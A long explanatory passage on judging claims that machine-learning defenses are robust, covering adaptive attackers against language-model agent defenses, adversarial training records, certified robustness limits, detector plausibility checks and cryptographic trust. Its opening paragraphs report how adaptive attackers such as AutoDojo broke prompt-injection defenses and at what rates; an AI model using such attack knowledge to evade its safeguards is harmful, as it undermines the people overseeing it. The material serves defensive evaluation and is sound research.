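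Defenses for language-model agents already face automated attackers. *AutoDojo* (2026) adapts its attacks to each defense instead of using a fixed list. In one test, five defenses stopped almost all of the fixed attacks, but only one of them, Progent, also held up against the adaptive ones. *CoDeL* (2026) reports that attacks on its own defense succeeded 8.1% of the time under AutoDojo and 12.4% under a second adaptive attacker, ASPI. For an earlier defense, Meta-SecAlign, the figures were 18.9% and 17.45%. The stronger attacker differed between the two defenses, so a test with only one attacker could mislead.

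*APEX* (2026), which presents another defense, reports that AutoDojo did little better than the original attacks in its setting. The paper leaves this result out of its stress tests, rather than presenting it as evidence of robustness, because the attack put too little extra pressure on the defense. It says a proper test would need stronger attacks. This is the right way to read a failed attack, although an assessor would still want to see the numbers.

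Many runs of one agent also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. An assessor should therefore prefer a few different agents to many runs of the same one, and ask which models the designers used and when. A defense that survived the agents of early 2025 has not been tested against those of late 2026, and repeating the test may cost only a few dollars.

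## Why adversarial training held up

Outsiders have been able to download two of the original adversarially trained networks since late 2017. Their best attacks have lowered the accuracy first measured under attack by only a few points, while many other defenses lost nearly all the robustness their designers had claimed. If an assessor can identify why these networks held up, some of the reasons may help in judging a defense that lacks such a record of outside testing.

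### One training step

Mądry and colleagues train a network by solving two problems, one inside the other:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over all images. The attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most (the inner problem), and the defender looks for weights that keep that loss low (the outer problem).

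On CIFAR-10, a training step starts with a batch of labeled images. The program moves each color value to a random point within 8 levels of the original and then takes seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, with the weights held fixed. This gives an altered image x_adv for each original. The program then changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered images:

θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(θ, x_adv, y)

The learning rate η sets the size of the change. The next time the program reaches the same originals, it attacks them again from new random starting points. A PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

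A very small model can illustrate how adversarial training changes the weights. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, 30 and 3, where positive numbers are evidence of a cat and negative numbers are evidence of a truck. The model multiplies each number by a weight of 0.1 and adds the results, so "cat" leads by 3.3. An ordinary training step on this cat image would increase both weights. An attacker who can change each number by up to 8 makes them 22 and −5, which cuts the lead to 1.7. The second number is now evidence of a truck, so adversarial training, which uses the altered image, lowers its weight. With the cross-entropy loss and a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes the weights to about 0.134 and 0.092 and raises the lead under the worst allowed change to about 2.5. Over many steps, the model stops relying on clues that the attacker can reverse, even if they are useful on unaltered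 images.

The weight update holds the altered image fixed, although changing the weights could change which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on altered training images fell steadily.

Adversarial training also needs a large network. Small networks trained against PGD learned to give every image the same label, although ordinary training worked on them.

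### Why later attackers could use the gradients

The adversarial training objective does not rule out gradient masking. Training lowers the loss on the images that the inner attack finds, and a network can achieve that either by becoming robust or by making the inner attack fail.

The second route is easy when the inner attack takes a single full-size step. If a color value is 100 and the budget is 8, that attack always ends at 92 or 108. The network can learn the right answer at those two values and still be wrong at 96. Mądry and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they trained with one-step attacks at large budgets. The networks overfitted to the few altered images the attack could produce and were not at all robust against PGD.

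A seven-step attack with a random start reaches many more points than a single-step attack, so it misses fewer adversarial examples. During training, the attack also keeps succeeding on many images, which prevents the loss from getting so close to zero that its gradient vanishes. Both effects make gradient masking less likely but don't rule it out.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the argument that adversarial training does more than spoil the gradients. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept about nine percentage points more accuracy under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, than under the best gradient attack, so the gradients were clearly helping the attacker. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that simple adversarial training cut Square Attack's success rate from 79.04% to 16.06%. A defense that only spoiled the gradients should have had little effect on Square Attack.

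The evidence is less favorable on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Croce and Hein found that Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced the network's accuracy to 88.6%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 90.6%. The network's gradients therefore obscured some adversarial examples, but the difference in accuracy was only about two percentage points.

### The record since 2017

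In 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues launched the *CIFAR10 challenge*, which invited anyone to attack a network trained with their method. They kept the weights secret at first but published a digital fingerprint of the file so that others could detect if the model was later swapped. Attackers submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images, and the organizers checked that the changes stayed within the perturbation budget and measured the network's accuracy on them. In December 2017 they released the weights and began listing white-box attacks.

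| Date | Attack on the released network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | PGD with 20 steps | 47.04% |
| August 2018 | The same attack with 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03% |
| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

The released network seems to be a separate copy from the one in the original paper, whose accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step attack. In two years, attackers lowered the released copy's accuracy by three percentage points. In April 2026, RobustBench still listed 44.04% as the lowest known accuracy, which differs from the 2019 figure by one image in 10,000.

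*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, which runs PGD toward each wrong class separately. Ordinary PGD may move toward the highest-scoring wrong class even when only a lower-scoring one can overtake the correct class within the perturbation budget. On a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and MultiTargeted found one in all of them. An improvement of this kind finds adversarial examples for the few images where a sound attack fails, which is consistent with the small drops in the table.

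The MNIST network's accuracy under attack fell even less. *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists 89.62% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts in November 2017, and 88.00% under the best attack in August 2021. The organizers stopped taking entries in May 2022. With a single start, accuracy under the same PGD attack was 92.52%, so the organizers' restarts lowered it more than twelve later entries from nine submitters did.

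These lists are incomplete because the organizers promised a place only to attacks that beat all earlier ones, so nobody can count the failed attacks. A 2018 copy of the CIFAR-10 page shows two white-box entries from outside the organizers' team, both by the same researcher.

Adversarial training also held up on other networks, so its record doesn't depend on one set of weights. *ME-Net* (2019), which proposed the pixel-deleting defense described earlier, also tested a different adversarially trained network, which kept 47.2% accuracy after seven attack steps and 45.0% after 1,000. *F²AT* (2023) reports 44.56% under AutoAttack for standard adversarial training on the usual large network. MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of TRADES, a 2019 variant that gives up some ordinary accuracy for robustness, from a reported 56.4% to 53.07%. *LAFEAT*, a later attack that also exploits a network's hidden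 layers, only matched the best result on the TRADES leaderboard.

None of these numbers is a proven minimum. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports an attack that succeeded on more images than AutoAttack for every robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet model tested, so some scores could still fall.

### Failures under the same name

Several methods whose paper titles include "adversarial training" or a similar phrase did far worse. Each changed how the altered training images are made. The table gives the designers' figures and Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results, all on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

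| Method | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering-based adversarial training | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.9% |

All three variants seemed much better than the original but turned out worse. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) describes models trained with a budget of only 4 levels, about ten times faster than TRADES. These models beat TRADES under most of the attacks their designers tried. Under AutoAttack, TRADES scored 53.1%, and the two bilateral models scored 29.4% and 26.9%. The three variants still added some robustness, since an ordinary network scores 0.0% on the same test.

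Single-step training can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network still resists the one-step attack used in training but its accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) compares a single-step method, N-FGSM, with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100 at four perturbation budgets. Under AutoAttack, the single-step networks came within about a percentage point of the ten-step ones at the three smaller budgets. Those results gave no sign of the failure at the largest budget, where the single-step networks had 0.00% accuracy and the ten-step ones had 4.13%.

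Fast training doesn't always fail, however. RobustBench lists two fast methods at 43.9% and 43.2%, close to the original's 44.0%.

Training on a fixed set of adversarial images made with other networks doesn't protect against white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues note that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way, because the attacker can make new ones for the network under attack. They also point to an early adversarial-training paper that reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale. That is more than enough to turn every image a uniform gray, so the reported accuracy must reflect the weakness of the single-step attack used to measure it.

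Adversarial logit pairing added a term to the training objective that rewarded similar logits for different images, such as an original and its altered copy. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) treated it as a state-of-the-art baseline. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye broke adversarial logit pairing the same year.

### How much robustness survived

The claim that held up is narrow. Under attack at the standard perturbation budget, the original CIFAR-10 network misclassifies more than half of the test images. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% for the same type of network.

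The protection also depends on the training budget and norm. The MNIST network resisted changes of up to 0.3, the budget used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. A model can also score well against ℓ∞ changes and very badly against ℓ1 changes, as the earlier comparison of norms showed. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network also withstood fairly large ℓ2 changes, but they measured this with PGD, and Square Attack later proved stronger than PGD on that network.

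Later teams kept the basic objective and added data, computation and larger networks. RobustBench gives these CIFAR-10 results:

| Year | Model | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Original network | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Training with extra unlabeled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
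| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Bartoldson and colleagues' network is almost as accurate on unaltered images as the leaderboard's undefended one, which scores 94.8%. But it is much larger, and an attacker can still make it misclassify about a fifth of the test images it would otherwise get right. *MixedNUTS* (2024) proposes another way to reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images, by mixing the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. Its entry scores 95.2% on those images and 69.7% under the strongest attack listed.

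In April 2026, the leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026. Wang measured the highest recent figure, 76.4%, for Bartoldson and colleagues' model with a new final stage. Without the new stage, the model scored 2.3 points lower on the same shortened test.

Earlier additions to adversarially trained models are a reason for caution about that gain. One of them, MeanSparse, removes small variations inside a network. Another, a neural ODE, replaces part of the network with a differential equation.

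| Addition | Base model alone | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 model | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 model | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Neural ODE on a 2021 model | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

All three additions raised the AutoAttack score, but an attack suited to each addition then left the combined model below the base model's own score. BPDA was the decisive change in the attack on MeanSparse. Wang's gain is only slightly larger than the 2.2 points that MeanSparse lost on the 2024 model. Until someone attacks Wang's complete defense with equal care, the best-supported CIFAR-10 figure remains 73.7%.

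### Rival explanations

Modest claims may explain why the low-scoring ICLR 2018 variant of adversarial training held up, but they can't explain the wider pattern. Mądry and colleagues claimed 47%, which left less room to fall than a claim of 90%. But in the AutoAttack comparison, three defenses with even lower claims, of 32.3%, 31.4% and 15.5%, all fell below 1%, while adversarially trained models with claims of 62.5%, 57.4% and 56.3% lost three points or less.

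Simplicity is a better candidate, but it helps outsiders measure robustness and doesn't produce it. An adversarially trained classifier is an ordinary network with no random steps or added filters, so standard attacks run on it without modification. An undefended network is just as simple, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack lowered nearly all models without robust training to less than 10% accuracy. The three failed variants in the table were also ordinary networks once training was over.

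A network's robustness score also becomes more credible as more people attack the network and fail, although their failures don make the network itself more robust. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* compares this process to the way cryptographic systems are tested. The MNIST list has enough separate attackers to add some credibility. For the CIFAR-10 network, the agreement between MultiTargeted and AutoAttack is better evidence than the short list of entrants.

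If researchers publish hundreds of defenses, a few may last for years only because nobody finds the right attack, but luck probably does not explain why adversarial training held up. Suppose 100 defenses are all unsound and each has a 10% chance of escaping any given attack study. About ten would survive the first study and one would survive the second, and a third study would probably break it. Real studies share methods, so an unsound defense could last longer than this. But Athalye and colleagues had already singled out adversarial training as a survivor in early 2018, and most of the evidence here came afterward. Luck also would not explain why other teams got similar results from new networks, or why adding data and computation to the same objective raised the score by almost 30 points.

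The remaining explanation is that the training goal matches the test goal. This explanation makes predictions that could have failed. A weaker training attack should give less robustness, and training with a single-step attack sometimes loses all of it. Protection should fade outside the perturbation budget and norm used in training, and it does. A larger network should reach a lower worst-case loss, and Mądry and colleagues found this when they enlarged theirs.

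The comparison between N-FGSM and ten-step PGD is the most direct evidence, because it used the same network design and the same test for both. The failed variants are weaker evidence because they differ from the original in several ways. Bilateral training, for instance, also alters the labels.

The match between goals explains why the networks are robust. The original score was accurate partly because Mądry and colleagues needed a working attack to train the network, so they already had a good one when they tested it. Designers of a filter or detector can finish the defense without building an attack that works on it.

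### Signs to look for in a new defense

An assessor can check for several of these features in a defense that nobody outside the design team has attacked. The most informative check is whether attacks with different losses agree. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) concludes that no loss is reliable on its own. For one fast-trained model, the attack with the best single loss reduced accuracy to 46.62%, and an attack with a combination of losses reduced it to 44.50%.

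Croce and Hein's results show how much larger the disagreement can be when an evaluation is weak. The table groups the 28 deterministic CIFAR-10 models discussed earlier by the gap between APGD's results with the cross-entropy loss and its results with the targeted DLR loss.

| Difference between the two losses | Models | Reported accuracy fell by more than ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 points | 17 | 1 |
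| More than 4 points | 11 | 9 |

The difference was half a point for the original adversarially trained network and 40 points for the weaker bilateral model. In the one exception among the 17, both losses left about 2% accuracy or less, so the designers would have found the problem by running either attack. The four-point boundary comes from the same data it separates, so it would probably separate new models less well.

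Running an attack for more steps is a weaker check. Between 7 and 1,000 steps, the accuracy of the three ME-Net versions fell by about 15 points, while that of the adversarially trained network fell by two. This difference should have worried readers. But the ME-Net scores had almost stopped falling by 1,000 steps, at about 52%, far above the 32% that Tramèr and colleagues later measured for a version combined with adversarial training.

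If a new defense builds on an adversarially trained model, its designers should report how the base model performs alone, and they should attack the added part directly. In the three examples above, comparison with the base model showed that an apparent gain was a loss. An assessor can also ask another team to retrain the defense from the published code, because a similar score from new weights makes it less likely that the original score came from a lucky training run.

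Finally, the designers should predict where the defense will fail and show that it does, as the MNIST network did on perturbations slightly larger than those used in training. A correct prediction also supports their explanation of why the defense works.

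## Theoretical limits on what a defense can claim

An assessor can sometimes judge a robustness claim before anyone attacks the defense, because a few claims are mathematically impossible and others would imply a result far beyond anything the field has achieved. Theory also helps explain why designers rarely prove that a defense is robust.

### Why exhaustive checking is hard

Most image classifiers consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs max(0, z), so it passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly find its worst output within a perturbation budget. This is difficult to do for every combination of on and off units, because a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

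In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU neural network maps some input in a given range to an output in a given range. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each clause of the puzzle lists three conditions, such as "A, or B, or not C", and at least one of them must hold. The task is to make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes a score for each clause:

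y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the three conditions. The score is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. The network then adds up the scores. If the puzzle has 50 clauses, an input whose scores total 50 solves it. A fast way to decide whether such an input exists would therefore also quickly decide whether a puzzle of this kind has a solution.

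Real inputs can be fractions, so the network also needs units that keep each input close to 0 or 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof, including in this step. It also showed that the problem stays hard for a network with one output and a single layer of ReLUs. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) applies Katz and colleagues' result to the search for the worst change when each input value has its own permitted range, as under an ℓ∞ budget.

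These results limit attacks as well as proofs. If NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, every fast attack, including any standard suite, must miss the adversarial examples in some networks. The defender is also at a disadvantage because an adversarial example is quick to check, whereas under a similar assumption, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness.

### What this means for a particular network

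NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so a given network may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. They checked ten properties. One was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. The verifier completed 166 of the 171 checks and ran out of time on the other five. It often had to try both settings for only about 10% of the ReLUs before the rest were determined.

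Verification time grew quickly with the size of the permitted change. For one input, the verifier took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 would alter the network's advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. When the permitted change is small, most ReLUs can't switch between on and off. If only 20 can, the verifier has at most about a million combinations of on and off states to check, however large the network is.

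*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that a modern verifier with 45 seconds per query ran out of time on only 1% to 5% of instances across four datasets. Designers therefore can't justify a missing certificate (a proof that no allowed change alters the output) just by saying that verification is NP-complete. They should say which verifier they tried, how long they ran it and how many images it left undecided.

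Finding an adversarial example is NP-complete, which makes it hard in the worst case, but standard attacks find one for almost any image on an undefended classifier. NP-completeness therefore doesn't show that a defense is secure.

Even if the exact problem is hard, an approximate answer may be easier to get. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) gives the example of MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting a set of linked points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. No fast exact method is known, but a simple approximate method always achieves at least half the maximum. For neural networks, approximation may be hard too. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), if a narrow network runs repeatedly on its own output, even estimating its worst output to within a certain fixed error is NP-hard.

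### The gap between certified and empirical accuracy

Many verifiers save time by tracking only the range of values that each unit can take. This method, interval bound propagation, can lose a lot of information. Suppose a color value of 100 can move between 92 and 108, and two units, a and b, both copy it. If the cat's lead is 5 + a − b, it is always 5. But the method treats a and b as independent, so it calculates a lowest possible lead of 5 + 92 − 108 = −11 and can't certify the image.

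Training a network to keep these ranges narrow reduces its ordinary accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) both train such a network with help from an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

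| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma, teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| De Palma, certified student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Melis and colleagues, teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| Melis and colleagues, certified student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

De Palma's certified figures cover the first 500 test images. Melis and colleagues tried to certify only ten images for their teacher model, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and certified none.

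The gap between the last two columns can come from weak attacks, weak proofs or both. For Melis and colleagues' student model, the gap is 0.85 percentage points, so AutoAttack overstated its robust accuracy by at most that much. For the teacher models, the gap is about 42 points, and we can't tell from the two figures alone how much of it comes from each cause.

The long record of attacks on adversarially trained networks suggests that most of the gap between the teachers' proven accuracy and their accuracy under attack comes from weak proofs. The students' results are weaker evidence on this point, because training that makes a network easy to verify may also make it easy to attack thoroughly. An assessor who needs at least 35% robust accuracy on the test images can rely on a proof for the student. The teacher scores higher under attack, but the assessor must still argue that the attack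 missed very little.

The gap between the best published certified accuracy and the best accuracy under attack is harder to interpret. At the same budget, Melis and colleagues list 35.84% as the highest certified accuracy for a ReLU network and 40.39% for SortNet, a network designed to limit how fast its outputs can change. The best-supported score under attack is 73.7%, about 33 points above SortNet's. But SortNet labels only 54.8% of unaltered images correctly, so better proofs could not raise its certified accuracy to 73.7%. The higher-scoring network was also much larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. De Palma notes that synthetic images help designs like SortNet too, so 40.39% may not be the certified record.

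Certified accuracy for ReLU networks has risen by only about four points since 2018, when Gowal and colleagues reported 32%, while the best AutoAttack score has risen by almost 30 points. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this budget. If a new paper certified 60% with an ordinary ReLU network, an assessor would have good reason to check the verifier's code and the exact threat model first.

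### From detecting to classifying

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, given unlimited computing time, a detector robust to perturbations of a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations half that size. Many researchers had expected detection to be easier than robust classification.

A detector is robust on an image if it accepts and correctly labels the original, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget ε. Suppose a detector mislabels or rejects a share α of unaltered images and fails to be robust on a share β of images. Tramèr's theorem then implies that a classifier exists with an error of at most α on unaltered images and at most β under attack with a budget of ε/2.

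The classifier first runs the detector and returns its label if the detector accepts the input. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If there is no such image, it guesses.

Suppose a detector is robust on a cat picture for changes of up to 8 levels, and it rejects a version that an attacker has changed by up to 4 levels. The original lies within 4 levels of the altered picture, so the search will find at least one image the detector accepts. Any image it finds is within 4 + 4 = 8 levels of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the classifier answers "cat".

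Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If we send each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two wrong bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The search makes the classifier impractical, because even if each color value in a pixel can change by at most 4 levels, the number of candidate images can have 2,932 digits. The detector is usually a neural network, and no known method can search it efficiently in every case. Still, the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used.

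Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, we can build a detector for ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labeled neighbor within ε/2. This detector needs a similar search, and its accuracy on unaltered images can be as low as the classifier's accuracy under attack. Computing time aside, letting a defense reject images at most roughly doubles the perturbation budget it can withstand.

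### A plausibility check for detectors

The theorem lets an assessor compare a new detector with robust classifiers, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. When the designers reported only separate error rates, he subtracted their sum from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had 5% ordinary errors, 20% false alarms and 19% missed attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 4, which implies at least 56% robust accuracy. The best classifier he knew of had 10% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.

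The table gives some of the other comparisons.

| Designers of the detector | Images and budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
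| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

The published results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. Tramèr describes these implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, but the margins vary. Nine would beat the best known classifier by more than ten points on at least one test, and the other three by two to seven. None of the 12 papers claimed a breakthrough in classification.

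Classifiers have improved since 2021, so an assessor should repeat the comparison with current scores. Lee and colleagues' result would still be remarkable, because it implies 81% accuracy at 10/255, while the best model on RobustBench has 73.7% at 8/255 and its accuracy can't be higher at a larger budget.

One detector for handwritten digits supposedly kept at least 74% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, which is impossible. That budget is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could usually substitute the other image.

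Certified results fit the theorem well. Tramèr found a certified detector with 37% accuracy at 8/255 and a certified classifier with 39% at 4/255. At 16/255 and 8/255, the accuracies were 32% and 33%. He warns that this comparison means less than the others because unlimited computing time would obviously help with certification.

### When an implausible claim could be true

The theorem proves only that a slow classifier would exist. A detector's designers could reply that slow classifiers may be far more robust than fast ones, in which case their result would not be surprising.

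Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether this is so, but he gives reasons to doubt it. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the remaining failures on new images seem to come from too little data rather than too little computation. His classifier also uses its extra computing time only after training, which should help less than unlimited training time. However, researchers have constructed artificial tasks where robust classification requires enormous computation.

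Progress can also make a once implausible level of robustness achievable. In 2018, when the original adversarially trained network scored 44.0%, an assessor would have had good reason to doubt a claim of 73.7% at the same budget. A claim of a large jump in robustness therefore needs stronger evidence, but the size of the jump doesn't justify rejecting the claim outright.

The comparison also doesn't provide an attack. The proof shows how to turn a mistake by the slow classifier into a failure of the detector, but someone still has to find the mistake. Carlini and Wagner had to build working attacks to show that the ten detectors they studied could be evaded.

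Some designers may also have claimed less than the comparison assumes. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case. A paper that says only that its detector catches certain known attacks could be correct. The theorem also needs a distance measure under which two changes made together are never larger than the sum of their separate sizes. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which counts neighboring altered pixels, doesn't have this property.

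A detector can pass the check and still be weak. Roth and colleagues' detector implied a classifier 13 points below the best known, yet it was among the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. The check is therefore most useful for deciding which claims to test first with a strong adaptive attack. If a detector's reported result implies a classifier that would beat every known one at half the budget, an assessor can ask the designers to explain where the extra robustness comes from and to let outsiders attack the complete system.

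## How cryptographers decide to trust an unbroken system

Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are secure, so cryptographers have much the same problem as someone assessing a defense without a certificate. People trust the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher, mainly because experts have attacked it for decades without finding a practical break. Whether a machine-learning defense could earn trust the same way depends on how cryptographers organize their attacks and how often systems that survive the early attacks fail later.

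### What cryptographers ask of a new system

Designers publish everything about a system except its keys, and they state its security level in bits. A level of n bits means that the best attack should take about 2ⁿ operations. AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so a machine testing a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. If an attack cut the work to 2⁶⁴ steps, the same machine could finish in about seven months.

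Cryptanalysts, the researchers who attack these systems, also publish attacks on weakened versions. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds. Known attacks on a seven-round version take less work than trying every key, though they are still impractical. The other three rounds are a safety margin. If an attack reaches eight rounds, users get a warning while the full cipher is still safe.

Many systems come with a reduction, a proof that anyone who can break the system can also solve some well-studied mathematical problem with similar effort. Cryptanalysts can then concentrate on that problem, which several systems may share. A reduction doesn't prove that the problem is hard, and the reduction itself may be wrong. *The error rate of algorithm analyses* (Bernstein, 2025) describes XCB-AES, a disk-encryption method built on AES. A refereed paper from 2007 claimed to prove that breaking XCB-AES was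 about as hard as breaking AES, and XCB-AES became a standard in 2010. A later refereed paper found a flaw and offered a new proof for normal disk-block lengths. In October 2024, two teams published fast attacks that work at those lengths. Bernstein concludes that nobody knows how often such proofs are wrong.

A proof may also be correct but apply to a slightly different system from the one proposed. Schwabe (2025), in *Some lessons learned from NIST PQC*, gives an example from Kyber, an encryption system he co-designed. The first version compressed its public key, but the proof applied only to a version without compression.

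Finally, cryptographers hold open competitions, in which designers submit systems and then spend years attacking each other's. NIST, the US standards agency, chose AES this way. Bernstein estimated from the 15 AES submissions that about a third of new systems are publicly broken within 12 months. The sample is small (five of the 15 were broken, giving a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 62%), but a later competition provides many more cases.

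### The 69 post-quantum submissions

In 2017, NIST posted 69 complete submissions to a competition for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attackers with quantum computers. Most were encryption systems and some were digital signatures. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many had since failed.

Bernstein called a submission broken if published work showed that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128, the minimum security level NIST required of every submission. NIST estimated that finding an AES-128 key takes 2¹⁴³ elementary logic operations, or about 33,000 for each key tried. Bernstein considered only the original 2017 designs, ignored programming errors, and counted a system as unbroken whenever it was unclear how much computation an attack required.

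| Group | Systems | Broken by November 2023 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Not broken during round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Selected by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Attackers broke 21 of the 69 systems (30%) in round 1, which ended in January 2019, a rate close to the AES estimate. The second row matters more to an assessor because its 48 systems had already survived a round of public attacks by experts, and a quarter of them still failed within the next five years. Bernstein warns that the true failure rates could be much higher, since the table includes only breaks found and published.

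Most of the breaks were severe. Researchers had demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33 systems and estimated that attacks on the other 13 would take between 2³⁵ and 2¹²¹ operations. One attack forged signatures or recovered equivalent keys for WalnutDSA in under a second. Another recovered a key for Rainbow, a signature system that had reached round 2, in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

None of the breaks came from a quantum attack, even though the competition was about resisting quantum computers. Bernstein suggests that the rules may have discouraged people from looking for one. An attack could beat the AES-128 threshold by using fewer than about 2¹²⁸ ordinary operations or 2⁶⁴ quantum ones, and for almost all submissions the best known attacks were closer to the ordinary target. A good record in a contest is therefore mostly evidence of resistance to the kinds of attack its rules reward.

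### Did NIST choose worse than chance?

The systems NIST selected failed at a higher rate than the full group it chose from. It kept 10 of the 12 systems that failed later, but only 18 of the 36 that have not failed. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would do this badly less than 1% of the time. One explanation he offers is that NIST favored faster systems and that faster systems tend to be less secure.

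The 1% figure overstates the evidence. It is the chance that at least ten of the 28 selected systems fail and that no more than 12 of all 48 do, and the second condition makes the result look rarer. Given 12 failures, a random choice of 28 systems would include at least ten of them about 4% of the time.

Bernstein cautions that the calculation treats breaks as independent when some are not. One paper broke four of the ten selected systems that failed, because all four used the same type of error-correcting code. Another broke two related systems that their designers had merged. If we count each of these families as one system, six of 24 selected systems failed, compared with two of the other 20. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 19% of the time.

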